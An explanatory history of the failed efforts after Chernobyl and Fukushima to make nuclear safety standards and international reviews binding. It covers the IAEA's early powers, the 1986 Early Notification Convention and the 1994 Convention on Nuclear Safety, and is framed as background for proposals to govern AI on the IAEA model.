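# Failed attempts to make nuclear safety rules binding after Chernobyl and Fukushima, and what they suggest for AI

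## What a binding nuclear safety rule could mean

Nuclear safety means preventing accidents at nuclear installations and limiting the damage when one happens. Each country oversees its own power plants through a national regulator, which licenses and inspects them and can order them to shut down. No worldwide body has those powers. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental organisation based in Vienna since 1957, publishes safety standards and sends expert teams to states that invite them.

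The explosion at the Chernobyl plant in the Soviet Union in April 1986 and the meltdowns at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan in March 2011 put this arrangement in question. After each accident, some governments proposed to make international standards or outside reviews compulsory. They obtained a duty to report accidents, a treaty of general principles whose parties review one another's national reports, and a political declaration, but no duty to admit reviewers and no technical standard that anyone could enforce. This record is relevant to artificial intelligence (AI) because people who propose international rules for AI often take the IAEA as their model.

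### Four obligations under one word

"Binding" can refer to at least four obligations, and a state may accept one of them while refusing the others.

| Obligation | What it requires | A nuclear example | Position before 1986 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to notify | The state tells other states about an accident | The Early Notification Convention of 1986 | No worldwide duty; a reporting rule for projects that the IAEA assisted |
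| Binding standard | The state meets a set safety requirement | IAEA radiation limits at an assisted project | Assisted projects only |
| Compulsory review | The state admits outside experts, whether or not it wants them | IAEA safety inspections at an assisted project | Assisted projects only, and abandoned in 1976 |
| Penalty | The state bears a cost for failing in any of these | Loss of IAEA assistance | Assisted projects only |

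If a safety standard is binding but there is no outside review, each government judges its own compliance. Making review compulsory doesn't solve this without such a standard, because governments are free to ignore the reviewers' advice.

The IAEA's founders had meant the agency to go much further than it did. Under the Statute of the IAEA, the treaty that created it, a state that set up a nuclear project with the agency's help had to follow the agency's health and safety measures and admit its inspectors. If the inspectors found a breach, the Board of Governors, the member states that direct the agency's work, had to report it to all members and to the United Nations Security Council and General Assembly. If the state still did not correct the breach, the Board could cut off assistance and call for the return of materials, and the agency could suspend the state's membership rights. The safety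 standards applied to a state's other atomic energy activities only if the state asked for them.

In March 1960 the Board turned these powers into working rules, which the IAEA published as *The Agency's Health and Safety Measures* (1960). A state that received assistance agreed to meet the IAEA's basic standards or others the agency had approved. It had to report any "major incident" within 48 hours of detecting it. The term covered any event that exposed a person to more than 12 rem, roughly fifty years of average natural radiation, and any fault that might cause such exposure. The IAEA could inspect the more hazardous operations twice a year, and could return after a major incident or when the Board instructed it to.

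These rules would have covered much of the world's nuclear industry if states had obtained their reactors and fuel through the IAEA, as the drafters expected. David Fischer, who helped negotiate the Statute and then worked at the agency for over twenty years, makes this point in *History of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1997). Instead, a handful of advanced countries supplied nuclear technology to the rest, and the IAEA's safety rules governed very little. The agency never formally appointed a safety inspector, and Fischer mentions only a few safety inspections, all in the early 1960s. In February 1976 the Board replaced routine safety inspections with advisory missions, which needed the state's agreement. The IAEA had therefore already held and given up a power of compulsory review when Chernobyl exploded ten years later.

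Some required outside review survived at research reactors. The IAEA began assessing their safety in 1972, chiefly, according to Fischer, because its project and supply agreements required it. States accepted the review as a condition of getting a reactor or its fuel. The IAEA did not have this leverage over countries that could build or buy power plants without its help.

States also did not want a general duty to notify. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, the IAEA's Director General, Sigvard Eklund, recommended a convention on reporting accidents, but the Board decided that guidelines would be enough. The agency published them in January 1985 as *Guidelines on Reportable Events, Integrated Planning and Information Exchange*. They were not binding, and advised neighbouring states to agree among themselves on how to report a release that might cross a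 border.

The IAEA's checks against nuclear weapons, known as safeguards, work differently. Under the IAEA's model agreement for the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, a state accepts checks on all the nuclear material in its peaceful activities, and the agency decides when to inspect. When North Korea refused a special inspection in the early 1990s, the agency's Board found it in breach and reported it to the Security Council, according to *The IAEA Turns Forty* (IAEA Bulletin, 1997).

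### Standards that few states adopted

In 1974 the IAEA began to write a full set of safety standards for nuclear power plants. Utilities were then ordering 25 to 35 new plants a year, many of them the first in their country, and newcomers needed guidance. Some Western European safety experts resisted the programme at first, and there were suspicions, which Fischer calls unfounded, that it was a disguised attempt to impose American standards on the French and German industries. That same year, the IAEA's Board considered whether to make the standards binding and decided that they should be recommendations. By 1986 the IAEA had produced 60 documents (five codes and 55 more detailed guides) on choosing a site, designing and operating a plant, controlling quality and organising a national regulator.

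Few governments formally adopted the standards. In 1983 the IAEA surveyed 62 member states that had nuclear power plants or planned to build them. The US General Accounting Office, Congress's audit agency, reported the results in *Nuclear Power Safety* (1988), a study of whether the IAEA could take on a larger safety role. Of the states that replied, nine had officially endorsed the standards or used them as a regulatory requirement. Another 19 used them for training or as a reference when writing national rules, and two did not use them.

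These answers account for only 30 of the 62 states, so nine is a minimum. The nine were Argentina, Brazil, Czechoslovakia, Italy, Pakistan, Portugal, Switzerland, Thailand and Turkey. Portugal, Thailand and Turkey had no operating nuclear power plants. By GAO's count, the other six had 19 of the world's 396 reactors in February 1987. None of the nine had one of the five largest fleets, which belonged to the United States, the Soviet Union, France, Britain and Japan.

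Low endorsement did not necessarily mean unsafe plants. The IAEA had designed the standards largely to help developing countries start nuclear programmes, and the countries with the most reactors already had their own rules. States may also have followed the standards more closely than the survey suggests. When 47 of them answered another IAEA questionnaire in 1987, their regulatory bodies generally conformed to the recommendations on how such bodies should work. But the replies concerned offices and procedures, and provided little evidence about the reactors. IAEA engineering reviews from 1989 onwards found that Soviet-designed plants housed reactors and emergency generators in ordinary industrial buildings, with little bracing against earthquakes.

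### Reviews by invitation

The IAEA's best-known safety visits are made by its Operational Safety Review Teams, or OSARTs, which it created in 1982. A team of experienced people, often managers from plants in other countries, spends about three weeks at a power plant examining how the staff run it, including maintenance, training, radiation protection and emergency planning. The team compares what it sees with good practice elsewhere. It does not check whether the plant complies with national law or judge the plant's overall safety. GAO described the teams' reports as confidential and advisory, and noted that the IAEA did not systematically follow up on their recommendations. In Fischer's somewhat more favorable account, the agency writes to the government and presses for repairs if a mission finds glaring deficiencies, but in both accounts it has no power to order changes.

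The first IAEA review team went to South Korea in 1983. By the end of 1985 the IAEA had completed seven missions, two of them to the same unfinished plant in the Philippines, and no IAEA team had ever examined the reactor at Chernobyl. Invitations became far more common after the accident. By the end of 1995 there had been 79 missions to 69 plants in 28 countries, and only three IAEA members with operating power reactors (Belgium, India and Kazakhstan) had not received one. Anyone who argues for compulsory review has to account for the fact that a voluntary system reached nearly every nuclear country within about a decade. But the host government decided when to invite a team and which plant it would visit, so it could keep its worst plant from being reviewed.

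A second kind of mission examines the regulator. An early form of this service first visited Brazil in 1988, and it is now called the Integrated Regulatory Review Service, or IRRS. According to World Nuclear News in *IAEA is subject of an IRRS review mission for first time* (2024), the team evaluates a country's regulatory system for nuclear, radiation, waste and transport safety against the IAEA safety standards. Its report contains recommendations, suggestions and examples of good practice. These missions give the standards some force, because foreign colleagues may judge a regulator by them even if its government has never endorsed them, though the government must first request the visit.

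### The two accidents

The Chernobyl accident began with a safety test. The operators of the fourth reactor were checking whether a turbine that was slowing down could supply enough electricity to run the plant's pumps and instruments until the backup diesel generators started. To keep the test going, they withdrew most of the control rods, which restrain the nuclear reaction, and switched off important safety systems. In the early hours of 26 April 1986, the power surged within seconds to perhaps a hundred times its normal level. Two explosions tore the reactor open, and its graphite core burned.

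Investigators at first blamed the operators for the Chernobyl accident. In 1992, the IAEA's advisory group of safety experts published a later analysis that put much more weight on the reactor's design, including a control rod fault that had come to light in 1983 at a plant of the same type in Lithuania. Even if review had been compulsory in 1986, a mission might have noticed the operators' casual attitude to safety rules but missed the control rod fault, because missions at the time reviewed how plants were operated and not how they were designed.

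The Soviet authorities evacuated about 116,000 people in 1986 after the Chernobyl accident, and another 210,000 had moved from contaminated areas by 1996. Of the 134 people who developed acute radiation sickness, 28 died within three months, and two other people died at the plant from other injuries. By 1996 doctors had recorded about 800 cases of thyroid cancer among people exposed as children. That year, a conference held by the IAEA, the World Health Organization and the European Commission estimated that there would eventually be about 6,600 fatal cancers among the 7.1 million inhabitants of the contaminated regions. Its participants asked readers to treat the estimate with caution.

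Most of the radioactive material stayed in the Soviet Union, but a significant amount fell on central and northern Europe, in some places before the Soviet government had told anyone about the accident. Most people abroad received small doses of radiation. A United Nations scientific committee calculated that even in the worst-affected region outside the Soviet Union, the average person would receive 1.2 millisieverts over 70 years, compared with about 170 from natural sources. The disruption was out of proportion to these doses, because governments set different limits for radioactivity in food. Strawberries that could be sold in one country were illegal in the next, and the public grew alarmed and angry.

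On 11 March 2011 a magnitude 9 earthquake off the north-east coast of Japan cut the Fukushima plant off from the grid, and the tsunami that followed flooded most of its backup generators. Without power for cooling, the fuel in three reactors melted, and hydrogen explosions wrecked several buildings. The plant released much less radioactive material into the air than Chernobyl had, and the wind carried most of it out over the Pacific. Well over 100,000 people left their homes, and many stayed away for years. Instruments in other countries detected traces of the release, and governments restricted imports of Japanese food, but the doses there were negligible.

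Chernobyl is a better test than Fukushima of the common expectation that states will accept binding rules once an accident in one country has hurt people in others. The harm from Fukushima fell overwhelmingly on Japan, so the absence of a binding standard afterwards is weak evidence against that expectation. Chernobyl is stronger evidence against it, because the fallout crossed a dozen borders and contaminated much of Europe, giving the affected governments every reason to ask for more than a promise of earlier warning next time.

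## The 1986 convention on reporting accidents

Five months after Chernobyl, the IAEA's member states adopted a treaty meant to give earlier warning of nuclear accidents. The Soviet government had not officially told the IAEA about Chernobyl until two days after the explosion, and by then radiation had spread over much of Europe. On 21 May 1986 the IAEA's Board of Governors decided to call in experts to draft two treaties, one on reporting accidents and one on helping after them. Experts from 62 states wrote both in Vienna between 21 July and 15 August, according to the Board's report to the member states, *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986). The General Conference, the assembly of all IAEA members, met in special session on 24 September and adopted the treaties two days later. The treaty on reporting, the Convention on Early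 Notification of a Nuclear Accident, took effect on 27 October.

This pace owed much to earlier work. Between 1981 and 1984 the United States had tried and failed to interest other governments in a treaty on nuclear emergencies. GAO found that many of them thought it would intrude on matters within their own jurisdiction. They settled for guidelines, which the IAEA published in 1984 for assistance and in 1985 for notification. Soviet officials took no active part in drafting the guidelines, and their government did not follow them in April 1986. The experts who met that July therefore already had much of the content they needed, and they had just seen a government disregard the voluntary guidelines.

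The binding treaty covered less than the earlier guidelines. Argentina's expert complained that the draft left out the guidelines' recommendations on which events to report and on joint planning between neighbours. Iran's expert wanted the treaty to mention advance emergency planning, but withdrew the idea when the American expert objected. The drafters also made it very easy for the treaty to take effect. It needed the consent of only three states, and a signature alone could bind a state unless the state said it still had to ratify. By March 1987, 62 states had signed.

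### What the convention requires

The first five of the convention's 17 articles contain the duty to notify. Article 1, as it appears in the Centre for International Law's unofficial copy of the text, *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986), sets three conditions for this duty to apply. The accident must involve a listed facility or activity, it must release radioactive material or be likely to, and the release must have crossed a border, or be capable of crossing one, in a way "that could be of radiological safety significance for another State". The list covers every nuclear reactor "wherever located", including those on warships, as well as fuel plants, waste facilities, shipments of fuel and waste, and the radioactive sources used in hospitals, factories and spacecraft.

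Under Article 2, the state must "forthwith" notify the IAEA and any state that the accident has affected or may affect, giving the nature of the accident, its time and, where appropriate, its exact location. It must then "promptly" send any information that would help those states limit the harm. Article 2 doesn't set a deadline in hours for either step. The IAEA's 1960 rules for the projects it assisted did set a limit of 48 hours, about as long as the Soviet government took to report the Chernobyl accident.

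Article 5 lists what the information must include:

- the time, place and nature of the accident, and the facility involved
- the known or assumed cause, and how the accident is likely to develop
- the amount, composition and height of the release, as far as practicable
- the weather and water conditions needed to forecast where it will go
- the results of radiation monitoring
- the protective measures taken or planned outside the site
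- how the release will probably behave over time.

The state has to report only the data it has at the time, but it must send updates until the emergency is over. It may also mark information as confidential. According to Argentina's expert, this clause was originally a promise to use the information to protect health and not for political or commercial ends. The expert also regretted the loss of an article that would have required affected states to report their own radiation measurements, so that countries further downwind could track the cloud.

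Under Article 4, the IAEA passes on the reports it receives. The convention gives the agency no power to demand a report or to investigate an accident that a government has kept quiet about.

Under Article 11, parties that disagree over what the convention requires must first negotiate. If the dispute isn't settled within a year, either party may take it to arbitration or to the International Court of Justice, the UN court that hears cases between states. But a state can opt out of both procedures when it joins. A court ruling a year later would also come too late to warn anyone, and the convention sets no penalty for failing to report an accident.

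### Who judges the danger

The convention does not define "radiological safety significance", the phrase that determines whether a state has to report an accident. The government of the country where the accident happened is the first to judge whether the phrase applies, at a time when it may know little about the accident and has reasons to play it down.

Italy's expert refused to join the consensus over this point. With colleagues from Austria and Switzerland, the Italian expert had proposed that states also be required to report any release that led them to take emergency measures to protect their own population. The Soviet authorities began to evacuate Pripyat, the town next to the Chernobyl plant, on 27 April, a day before they told the IAEA. Under this proposal, the evacuation alone would have required a report, whatever Soviet officials believed about the risk to Sweden or Poland.

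Some experts answered that this proposal went beyond what the Board had asked them to write. The United States objected instead to any fixed definition of the threshold. Its State Department told GAO that states could not agree in advance on how to model the spread of a release, and that a numerical limit would require instant calculations from poor data. Officials might then delay a report while they worked out whether the release had reached the limit. This is a good argument against a numerical limit, but it doesn't apply to the Italian, Austrian and Swiss proposal, which required no calculation because a government knows when it has ordered an evacuation.

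Other states tried to narrow the gap by interpretation. The Dutch expert accepted Article 1 on the understanding that an accident would count if it set off a large protective response at home. Australia's expert wanted a presumption in favour of reporting. These statements went into the minutes, where they might influence a court, but the convention's text did not change. At the special session, Italy's delegate repeated that the duty to report would depend on the "exclusive judgement" of the country that had the accident (IAEA, *Record of the Fourth Plenary Meeting*, 1987). According to GAO, France and Italy doubted that the convention would prevent another delay like the Soviet one.

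Chernobyl would have met the conditions of Article 1 within hours, because a burning reactor core was clearly likely to send radioactive material abroad. A Soviet government that applied the convention in good faith would have had to report the accident on 26 April. The convention is weaker when accidents are smaller or slower, and when governments do not want to know how serious an accident is.

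### Accidents with nuclear weapons

The experts argued hardest over nuclear weapons. Argentina, France, Greece, India, Iran, Japan and Spain wanted states to report every nuclear accident that might endanger another country, whatever its source. Two of the five nuclear-weapon states resisted, including the United States. Until the day before the final meeting, the American expert had instructions to oppose even an implied reference to weapons. The expert cited national security and argued that weapons accidents were too small a public health hazard to need detailed obligations. India's expert replied that if such accidents were so unlikely, the weapon states would have virtually nothing to report and so no reason to object.

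On their last day, the experts approved a compromise, Article 3, which provides that states "may notify" others of accidents that Article 1 does not cover. States can do this without a treaty, so the article adds no duty. Its value lay in the weapon states' accompanying announcements that they would report weapons accidents voluntarily. All five made formal statements when the conventions opened for signature, though France reserved the right to withhold information that could endanger its national security. Spain had threatened to stay out of the convention if weapons were not covered, but joined the consensus because of these assurances. India's delegate, Raja Ramanna, still spoke of "congenital flaws", according to the IAEA's *Record of the Second Plenary Meeting* (1987).

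The weapon states did make some concessions. The convention covers military reactors and fuel plants, and the Swiss expert noted that no multilateral treaty had done so before.

### Assistance and compensation

The companion treaty, the Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident or Radiological Emergency, lets a state ask other states or the IAEA for experts, equipment and materials, and each decides what to offer. The requesting state directs the work on its own territory and may have to repay the cost.

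Luxembourg refused to sign the assistance treaty because of its rule on repayment. Luxembourg had no reactors, but one of the world's largest nuclear plants stood nine kilometres from its border, in France, and more than two thirds of its people lived within 30 kilometres of that plant. After a severe accident there, Luxembourg might have to evacuate many of them into France and then receive a bill from France for the help. Its delegate argued that, because existing treaties capped the damages victims could claim, Luxembourg could end up paying more for help than it received for its losses. It had asked for a clause making assistance free when it came from the state where the accident happened. Some of the larger nuclear-weapon states rejected this, though the delegate said that France had been understanding.

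The larger underlying question was who should pay for Chernobyl. Farmers across Western Europe had lost crops and milk because of the fallout and the limits their own governments had set. West Germany told the special session that the polluter should pay, and Britain offered to support a binding international system of compensation. Switzerland wanted liability without proof of fault. The West German minister reported that the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, had agreed in a letter that compensation deserved more attention. But the Soviet speech to the session, printed in the IAEA's *Record of the First Plenary Meeting* (1987), contained no offer to pay.

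The Soviet Union refused to compensate Western states, and no treaty required it to. It had joined neither the 1960 Paris convention nor the 1963 Vienna convention on liability for nuclear damage. During the drafting, Australia's expert had mentioned the general principle that a state must not let activities on its territory damage its neighbours. Western governments could have relied on that principle, but none took a claim to an international court. A successful claim would have set a precedent against any of them whose own reactor failed.

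### The proposals for binding standards and inspections

Reporting helps only after an accident, and some governments wanted the special session to deal with prevention as well. Austria's foreign minister, Peter Jankowitsch, asked for the most. He proposed that the IAEA write binding safety standards for existing and future plants, and that its specialists verify whether states met them. He said that extending safeguards, the IAEA's checks against nuclear weapons, to safety would be "a gigantic step" towards preventing another Chernobyl.

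Austria was an awkward sponsor, though. Its voters had rejected nuclear power in 1978, and Jankowitsch told the session that the standards were for a transition period that might lead every country to give up nuclear energy. Governments planning more reactors could easily see the proposal as a first step towards closing reactors.

West Germany's support carried more weight, because it had 21 reactors and said it meant to keep using nuclear power. Its minister, Walter Wallmann, asked states to update the IAEA's recommendations and make them mandatory. He also wanted every state to accept regular visits by OSART teams, which review plant operation for the IAEA, and said West Germany was ready to receive them. The third sponsor GAO names is Finland, which had four reactors.

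The table shows the positions of eight states, taken from the records of the session and, for the United States, from GAO's report. The reactor numbers also come from that report.

| State | Reactors, February 1987 | Binding standards | Compulsory review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austria | 0 | In favour, including for existing plants | In favour, by IAEA specialists |
| Finland | 4 | In favour of developing international standards | In favour of more international verification |
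| West Germany | 21 | In favour, based on the IAEA's recommendations | In favour, through regular OSART visits |
| Soviet Union | 50 | Proposed an agreement to follow IAEA technical recommendations | Made no proposal |
| Britain | 38 | Made no proposal | Against an international inspectorate |
| France | 49 | Against giving an international body responsibility for safety | Against, for the same reason |
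| India | 6 | Took no position | Took no position |
| United States | 100 | Against | Against |

The three sponsors had 25 of the world's 396 reactors. Britain, France and the United States had 187, so a rule without them would have missed nearly half of all reactors.

The Soviet position was closer to the sponsors' than one might expect. Boris Shcherbina, who led the delegation, proposed a long programme that included safety analyses of existing plants, a new generation of safer reactors and a central role for the IAEA. He also proposed an agreement that countries building or operating nuclear plants would follow the agency's technical recommendations. He did not mention inspectors, so each government would presumably have judged its own compliance.

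Britain's energy secretary, Peter Walker, opposed an international inspectorate on practical grounds. He said that reactors differed too much between countries, that inspectors would not share a language with the staff, and that inspectors needed to be permanently near the plants. He suggested instead that the IAEA assess national inspectorates and that experts compare how countries regulate. IRRS missions now do much the same when a country invites them.

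The French minister, Alain Madelin, objected on principle. He argued that if an international body took over part of the responsibility for a plant's safety, the national authorities would feel less responsible and safety would suffer. This was a serious objection to any scheme in which the IAEA would approve plants or order changes. It was a weaker objection to West Germany's request for regular OSART visits, because OSART teams only give advice and the national regulator would have kept all its powers. France did not object to the visits themselves, since it had already opened one of its plants to an IAEA team.

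India's speech dealt mostly with weapons. Ramanna wanted the IAEA to study safer reactor designs and welcomed the respect for national sovereignty in the assistance treaty, but he did not mention binding standards.

### Hans Blix and the expert group

The IAEA's Director General, Hans Blix, took a position between the two camps. He noted that aviation and shipping had long had binding international rules, and suggested this was because aircraft and ships share air space and sea lanes, whereas a nuclear plant stays on one state's territory. Chernobyl had weakened that distinction by showing that an accident's consequences could travel very far. Blix therefore asked governments to consider seriously whether they could agree on "some basic mandatory rules or criteria", and warned that agreement would be difficult because reactors varied in type and location.

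Blix suggested that the occasional OSART review missions might become more regular. Another possibility was for states to present their national safety systems at an international meeting for their peers to examine, as OECD countries already did with their economic policies. The Convention on Nuclear Safety, which states began to plan in 1991, took up the idea of peer review.

In November 1986 the IAEA brought together more than 170 experts from 48 countries to set priorities, and asked them whether some of its standards could become binding minimum rules. GAO gives two different accounts of their answer. According to its background chapter, the group proposed minimum rules to which states might commit themselves. According to its list of the group's conclusions, the IAEA standards should serve as a basis for common requirements, but safety should remain mainly a national responsibility and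 mandatory international rules "are not necessary". The list is more specific, so it is probably more accurate. Blix still thought general binding principles might be feasible, but nobody had made a concrete proposal by April 1988.

### The American objections

The United States had the largest fleet, and GAO recorded its reasons in the most detail. The first was sovereignty. The American ambassador to the IAEA described setting safety standards and inspecting plants as "jealously guarded national prerogatives" that most countries would be reluctant to hand over even in part. According to GAO, nearly all IAEA members believed that compulsory standards with international inspection would infringe their sovereignty. Yet these members had already accepted inspections of their nuclear material under safeguards. The US Department of Energy replied that safeguards only verify that material stays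 in peaceful use, and leave the state to regulate and run the plants.

The second objection was cost. The IAEA spent $38 million a year on safeguards, which covered some 900 facilities and other locations in 1986, and the State Department expected safety inspections to cost more. The agency would have needed experts on every type of reactor, and it was already short of qualified people. IAEA officials accepted that the system would be expensive but believed it would cost only a small fraction of what was spent on building and running the world's reactors. Money was scarce mainly because member states, including the United States, had chosen not to let the IAEA's budget grow. Member states also disagreed about how to spend it. Developing countries feared for their technical aid, and the nuclear-weapon states feared that inspectors would be diverted from safeguards.

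The third objection was that governments would settle on the "lowest common denominator". A standard that needs the agreement of every nuclear country can't be stricter than the least willing of them will accept, and a weak binding rule might give operators an excuse to do no more. The United States preferred voluntary guidelines, which also left it free to promote its own practices abroad. States might well have agreed only to a weak standard, but any country could still have exceeded it. Canada's minister told the session that Canadian standards had always gone beyond the IAEA's. The benefit of a binding minimum would have come at the worst plants, and some of the Soviet-designed plants that IAEA engineers examined a few years later might have failed even a modest one.

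Member states also proposed three smaller steps that would not have changed the content of safety rules. The first was for states to accept an OSART team whenever the IAEA asked, which would have made review compulsory and taken the choice of timing away from the host government. The second was for states to invite a team at fixed intervals. The third was for the IAEA's staff to report to the Board any case in which a government had ignored a team's advice. The fear of a weak standard and the argument about different reactor types are not strong objections to these steps, since OSART teams already visited many kinds of plant without applying a binding standard. States adopted none of the three. They gave the IAEA's safety programme an extra $2.3 million for 1987 and about $4 million for 1988, partly to pay for more visits by invitation.

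### The convention in use

Some states soon went further than the convention. Argentina and Brazil had signed their own protocol on prompt information in July 1986, and Finland and the Soviet Union made an agreement in January 1987. In December 1987 the European Community adopted a decision that requires a member state to notify the others when it takes widespread measures to protect its public in a radiological emergency. The Community's members accepted this without difficulty, although it is close to the trigger that Italy, Austria and Switzerland had failed to get in Vienna a little over a year earlier.

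Japan, a party to the convention, did not hide the Fukushima accident in March 2011, and television showed the explosions around the world, but there were complaints about the quality of the information Japan provided. Within days, the IAEA's Director General, Yukiya Amano, publicly asked Japan for faster and more detailed reports, then flew to Tokyo to press the request. In April, South Korea protested that it had received no proper warning before the plant's operator released thousands of tonnes of slightly radioactive water into the sea. The Japanese government considered the health risk insignificant. Article 1 left that judgement to Japan in the first instance, so the convention gave South Korea little basis for its protest.

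In the autumn of 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive substance that comes from used nuclear fuel. The pattern of measurements pointed to the southern Urals, where Russia reprocesses such fuel at its Mayak plant. Russia denied that there had been an accident, and no state has accepted responsibility. The amounts that reached other countries were too small to harm anyone, so even a government that knew about the release could have argued that it had no duty to report it. The IAEA could ask its members for measurements but had no right to inspect the suspected source.

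After Fukushima, Russia proposed tightening the duty to notify, but the parties have not amended the convention. The changes have been practical. The IAEA runs regular exercises and, since 2011, has run a secure website where governments can report and exchange information in an emergency. More than 120 states now belong to the convention, and each still decides for itself whether an accident on its territory is significant enough to report.

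## The 1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety

The first treaty on the safety of nuclear power plants came eight years after the Chernobyl accident, but governments spent less than three of those years negotiating it. The calls for binding rules that followed the accident had produced none by 1988. A commission reporting to the United Nations had called in 1987 for minimum standards and international inspection of reactors, and an international trade union confederation asked in 1989 for regular independent examinations. But in November 1991 GAO found that IAEA members still disagreed about compulsory standards, and that the United States still rejected them on the same grounds as before.

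### What revived the idea

After the communist governments of Eastern Europe fell in 1989, Western officials learned how poor some of the region's reactors were. They worried most about forty older Soviet-designed reactors, about a tenth of all those operating in the world. Many had no emergency core cooling system, which floods overheating fuel with water, and no structure to contain a radioactive release. Many were also in countries without an independent or effective regulator. Authorities had already shut down four in the former East Germany as unsafe, and Bulgaria was planning to close two more.

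The IAEA's safety reviews were voluntary, and each government chose which reactor to offer, if any. As a result, the agency's Operational Safety Review Teams (OSART) had visited only 13 of the 61 working Soviet-designed reactors by September 1991.

The nuclear industry had its own reason to accept outside rules. *The Practice of Peer Review in the International Nuclear Safety Regime* (Washington, New York University Law Review, 1997) describes a widespread belief in the industry that public opposition would keep stifling its growth until governments could offer credible assurances against another Chernobyl.

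In September 1991 the IAEA held a conference in Vienna on the future of nuclear safety, with 350 experts from more than 40 countries. Germany's environment minister, Klaus Töpfer, proposed a convention there. It is unclear how much he wanted it to require. According to GAO, he spoke of states committing themselves to "certain safety standards", but a 1994 American diplomatic cable mentions only "basic principles". The conference declared that safety "should be primarily enforced at national levels", but also saw a need for an international approach that all governments would adopt. The IAEA's General Conference then asked Hans Blix to outline what a treaty might contain.

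GAO thought that states might now agree to binding standards, and it advised the US Secretary of State to reconsider American opposition to them. The opportunity was brief. In December 1991, before the group that would write the treaty had met, a small group of experts convened by Blix recommended that the treaty emphasise general principles and procedures over technical details.

### From standards to principles

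The drafting group first met in May 1992, with 90 experts from 45 countries, and elected Zygmund Domaratzki of Canada's nuclear regulator as chairman. Jankowitsch and Flakus, IAEA staff who served as the group's secretaries, give the chronology in *International convention on nuclear safety*. At the first meeting, the experts agreed to take the main obligations from a draft of *Safety Fundamentals*, the most general of the IAEA's safety publications. The more detailed standards, guides and examples of practice ranked below it, and the treaty would leave them voluntary.

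The experts met seven times and finished in February 1994. Domaratzki's final report lists the major compromises that made agreement possible. One was to base the obligations on fundamental principles "without added detailed criteria", and Domaratzki notes that the group made this decision early.

GAO's *Nuclear Safety* (1993) drew on interviews with officials from 24 countries, 18 of which together operated 87 percent of the world's nuclear power plants. Only three countries wanted binding technical standards and an international body to oversee them, and two of these also wanted compulsory inspections. The other 21 favoured general principles and opposed international enforcement. GAO did not name the three, but none had a working nuclear power plant and all had neighbours that did, so they must have been three of Austria, Ireland, Italy and Portugal.

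This was a retreat from 1986, when West Germany and Finland had joined Austria in asking for stronger international rules. GAO interviewed Germany and Finland for its 1993 study, and both had reactors, so they must have been among the 21. They had been the only countries with nuclear plants to call for binding standards, and they no longer did.

The 21 countries repeated the objections raised in 1986, including the fear that a common standard would be weak. Officials from two of the three dissenting countries answered that Western plants already exceeded the standards under discussion, and that the aim was to bring the worst reactors up to a minimum.

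As a compromise, states could have made only the principles legally binding and reviewed one another against the IAEA's standards. Even some governments that opposed binding standards supported this, but others, including the United States, did not. The United States argued that a good review depended on the reviewers' experience. The experts could not agree in January 1993, and the finished treaty gives the standards no formal role. Its preamble merely notes that international guidelines exist and can provide guidance.

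American negotiators also resisted a smaller step, which was to have the IAEA check whether national reports were complete and consistent. Stoiber (1994), in *Status of the International Nuclear Safety Convention (INSC)*, a memo to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, reports that the IAEA might ask for this role. The delegation's draft instructions were to object.

### The case for a soft treaty

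American officials defended the general wording mainly by telling GAO that the countries with the weakest plants would probably refuse to sign a strict treaty they could not comply with. According to Stoiber, some governments feared that signing would put them "automatically in violation". If Russia, Ukraine and Bulgaria had refused to sign, a strict treaty would not have covered the most dangerous reactors.

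The argument is sound, but it does not justify everything the negotiators left out. A binding standard could have been phased in. In 1991 GAO had suggested temporarily exempting some of the old reactors, with a timetable for repairing or closing them. Nor does the weakness of Bulgaria's plants explain why the United States, which had a strong regulator, opposed using standards even as a yardstick. Stoiber's memo gives another motive, that detailed technical provisions "would intrude on the responsibility of national governments". States with strong regulators already preferred a treaty without such provisions, and the weak plants in other states gave them a respectable reason for it.

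The states with reactors also had the stronger bargaining position. Representatives of 84 countries met in Vienna from 14 to 17 June 1994 to adopt the treaty, and only about 30 countries had operating nuclear plants. The conference could decide by a two-thirds majority, so states without reactors might have outvoted those with them. But a nuclear safety treaty would be worth little if the states with reactors stayed out. According to the American instructions, the United States might have to reconsider taking part if states without reactors used their votes to reopen the main compromises. The conference adopted the text without a vote.

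The negotiators also narrowed the treaty's scope. Sixteen of the 24 countries in GAO's study wanted it to cover more than power plants, most often radioactive waste. They settled for a promise in the preamble to begin work on a separate waste treaty. In April 1993, during the drafting, there was an accident at a reprocessing plant inside a Russian military complex, a kind of facility the draft did not cover. India wanted to include military installations, and Finland proposed that states voluntarily declare that they would apply the same principles to them. The American and Canadian governments protested to Finland about its proposal. The finished treaty covers only land-based civil power plants, although the 1986 convention on reporting accidents had included military reactors.

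### What the articles require

The U.S. Senate's *Convention on Nuclear Safety* (1995) prints the treaty with the State Department's explanation of each article. The table sets out the articles that matter most here.

| Article | What the state must do | What the article leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 5, reporting | Report before every review meeting on how it has carried out each obligation | The state assesses itself |
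| 6, existing plants | Review their safety as soon as possible and urgently make "all reasonably practicable improvements" | What is practicable, and when a plant that cannot be improved must close |
| 8, regulator | Maintain a regulator with enough authority, staff and money, and separate its work effectively from the promotion of nuclear power | What counts as effective separation |
| 14, assessment | Ensure that experts assess a plant's safety before construction and throughout its life, and that inspections confirm its condition | The national regulator oversees this work, and no outsider need take part |
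| 17, siting | Have procedures for evaluating the hazards of a site, re-evaluating them as necessary, and consulting neighbours | How severe an earthquake or flood the plant must withstand |
| 18, design | Ensure several reliable layers of protection against a release, and use proven technology | How many layers, and how reliable |
| 20, review meetings | Meet with the other parties to review the national reports | The parties settle the procedure among themselves |
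| 24, attendance | Send a delegate to the meetings | Whom to send |

All of these duties are legally binding, but a breach is easier to prove when the duty concerns reporting or attendance than when it concerns the condition of the reactors. Most of the articles on safety oblige a state to "take the appropriate steps" towards a result. A government whose reactor has two layers of protection can say that it took the steps it considered appropriate, even if its neighbour's reactor has four. But everyone can see when a state has failed to submit its report or attend a meeting.

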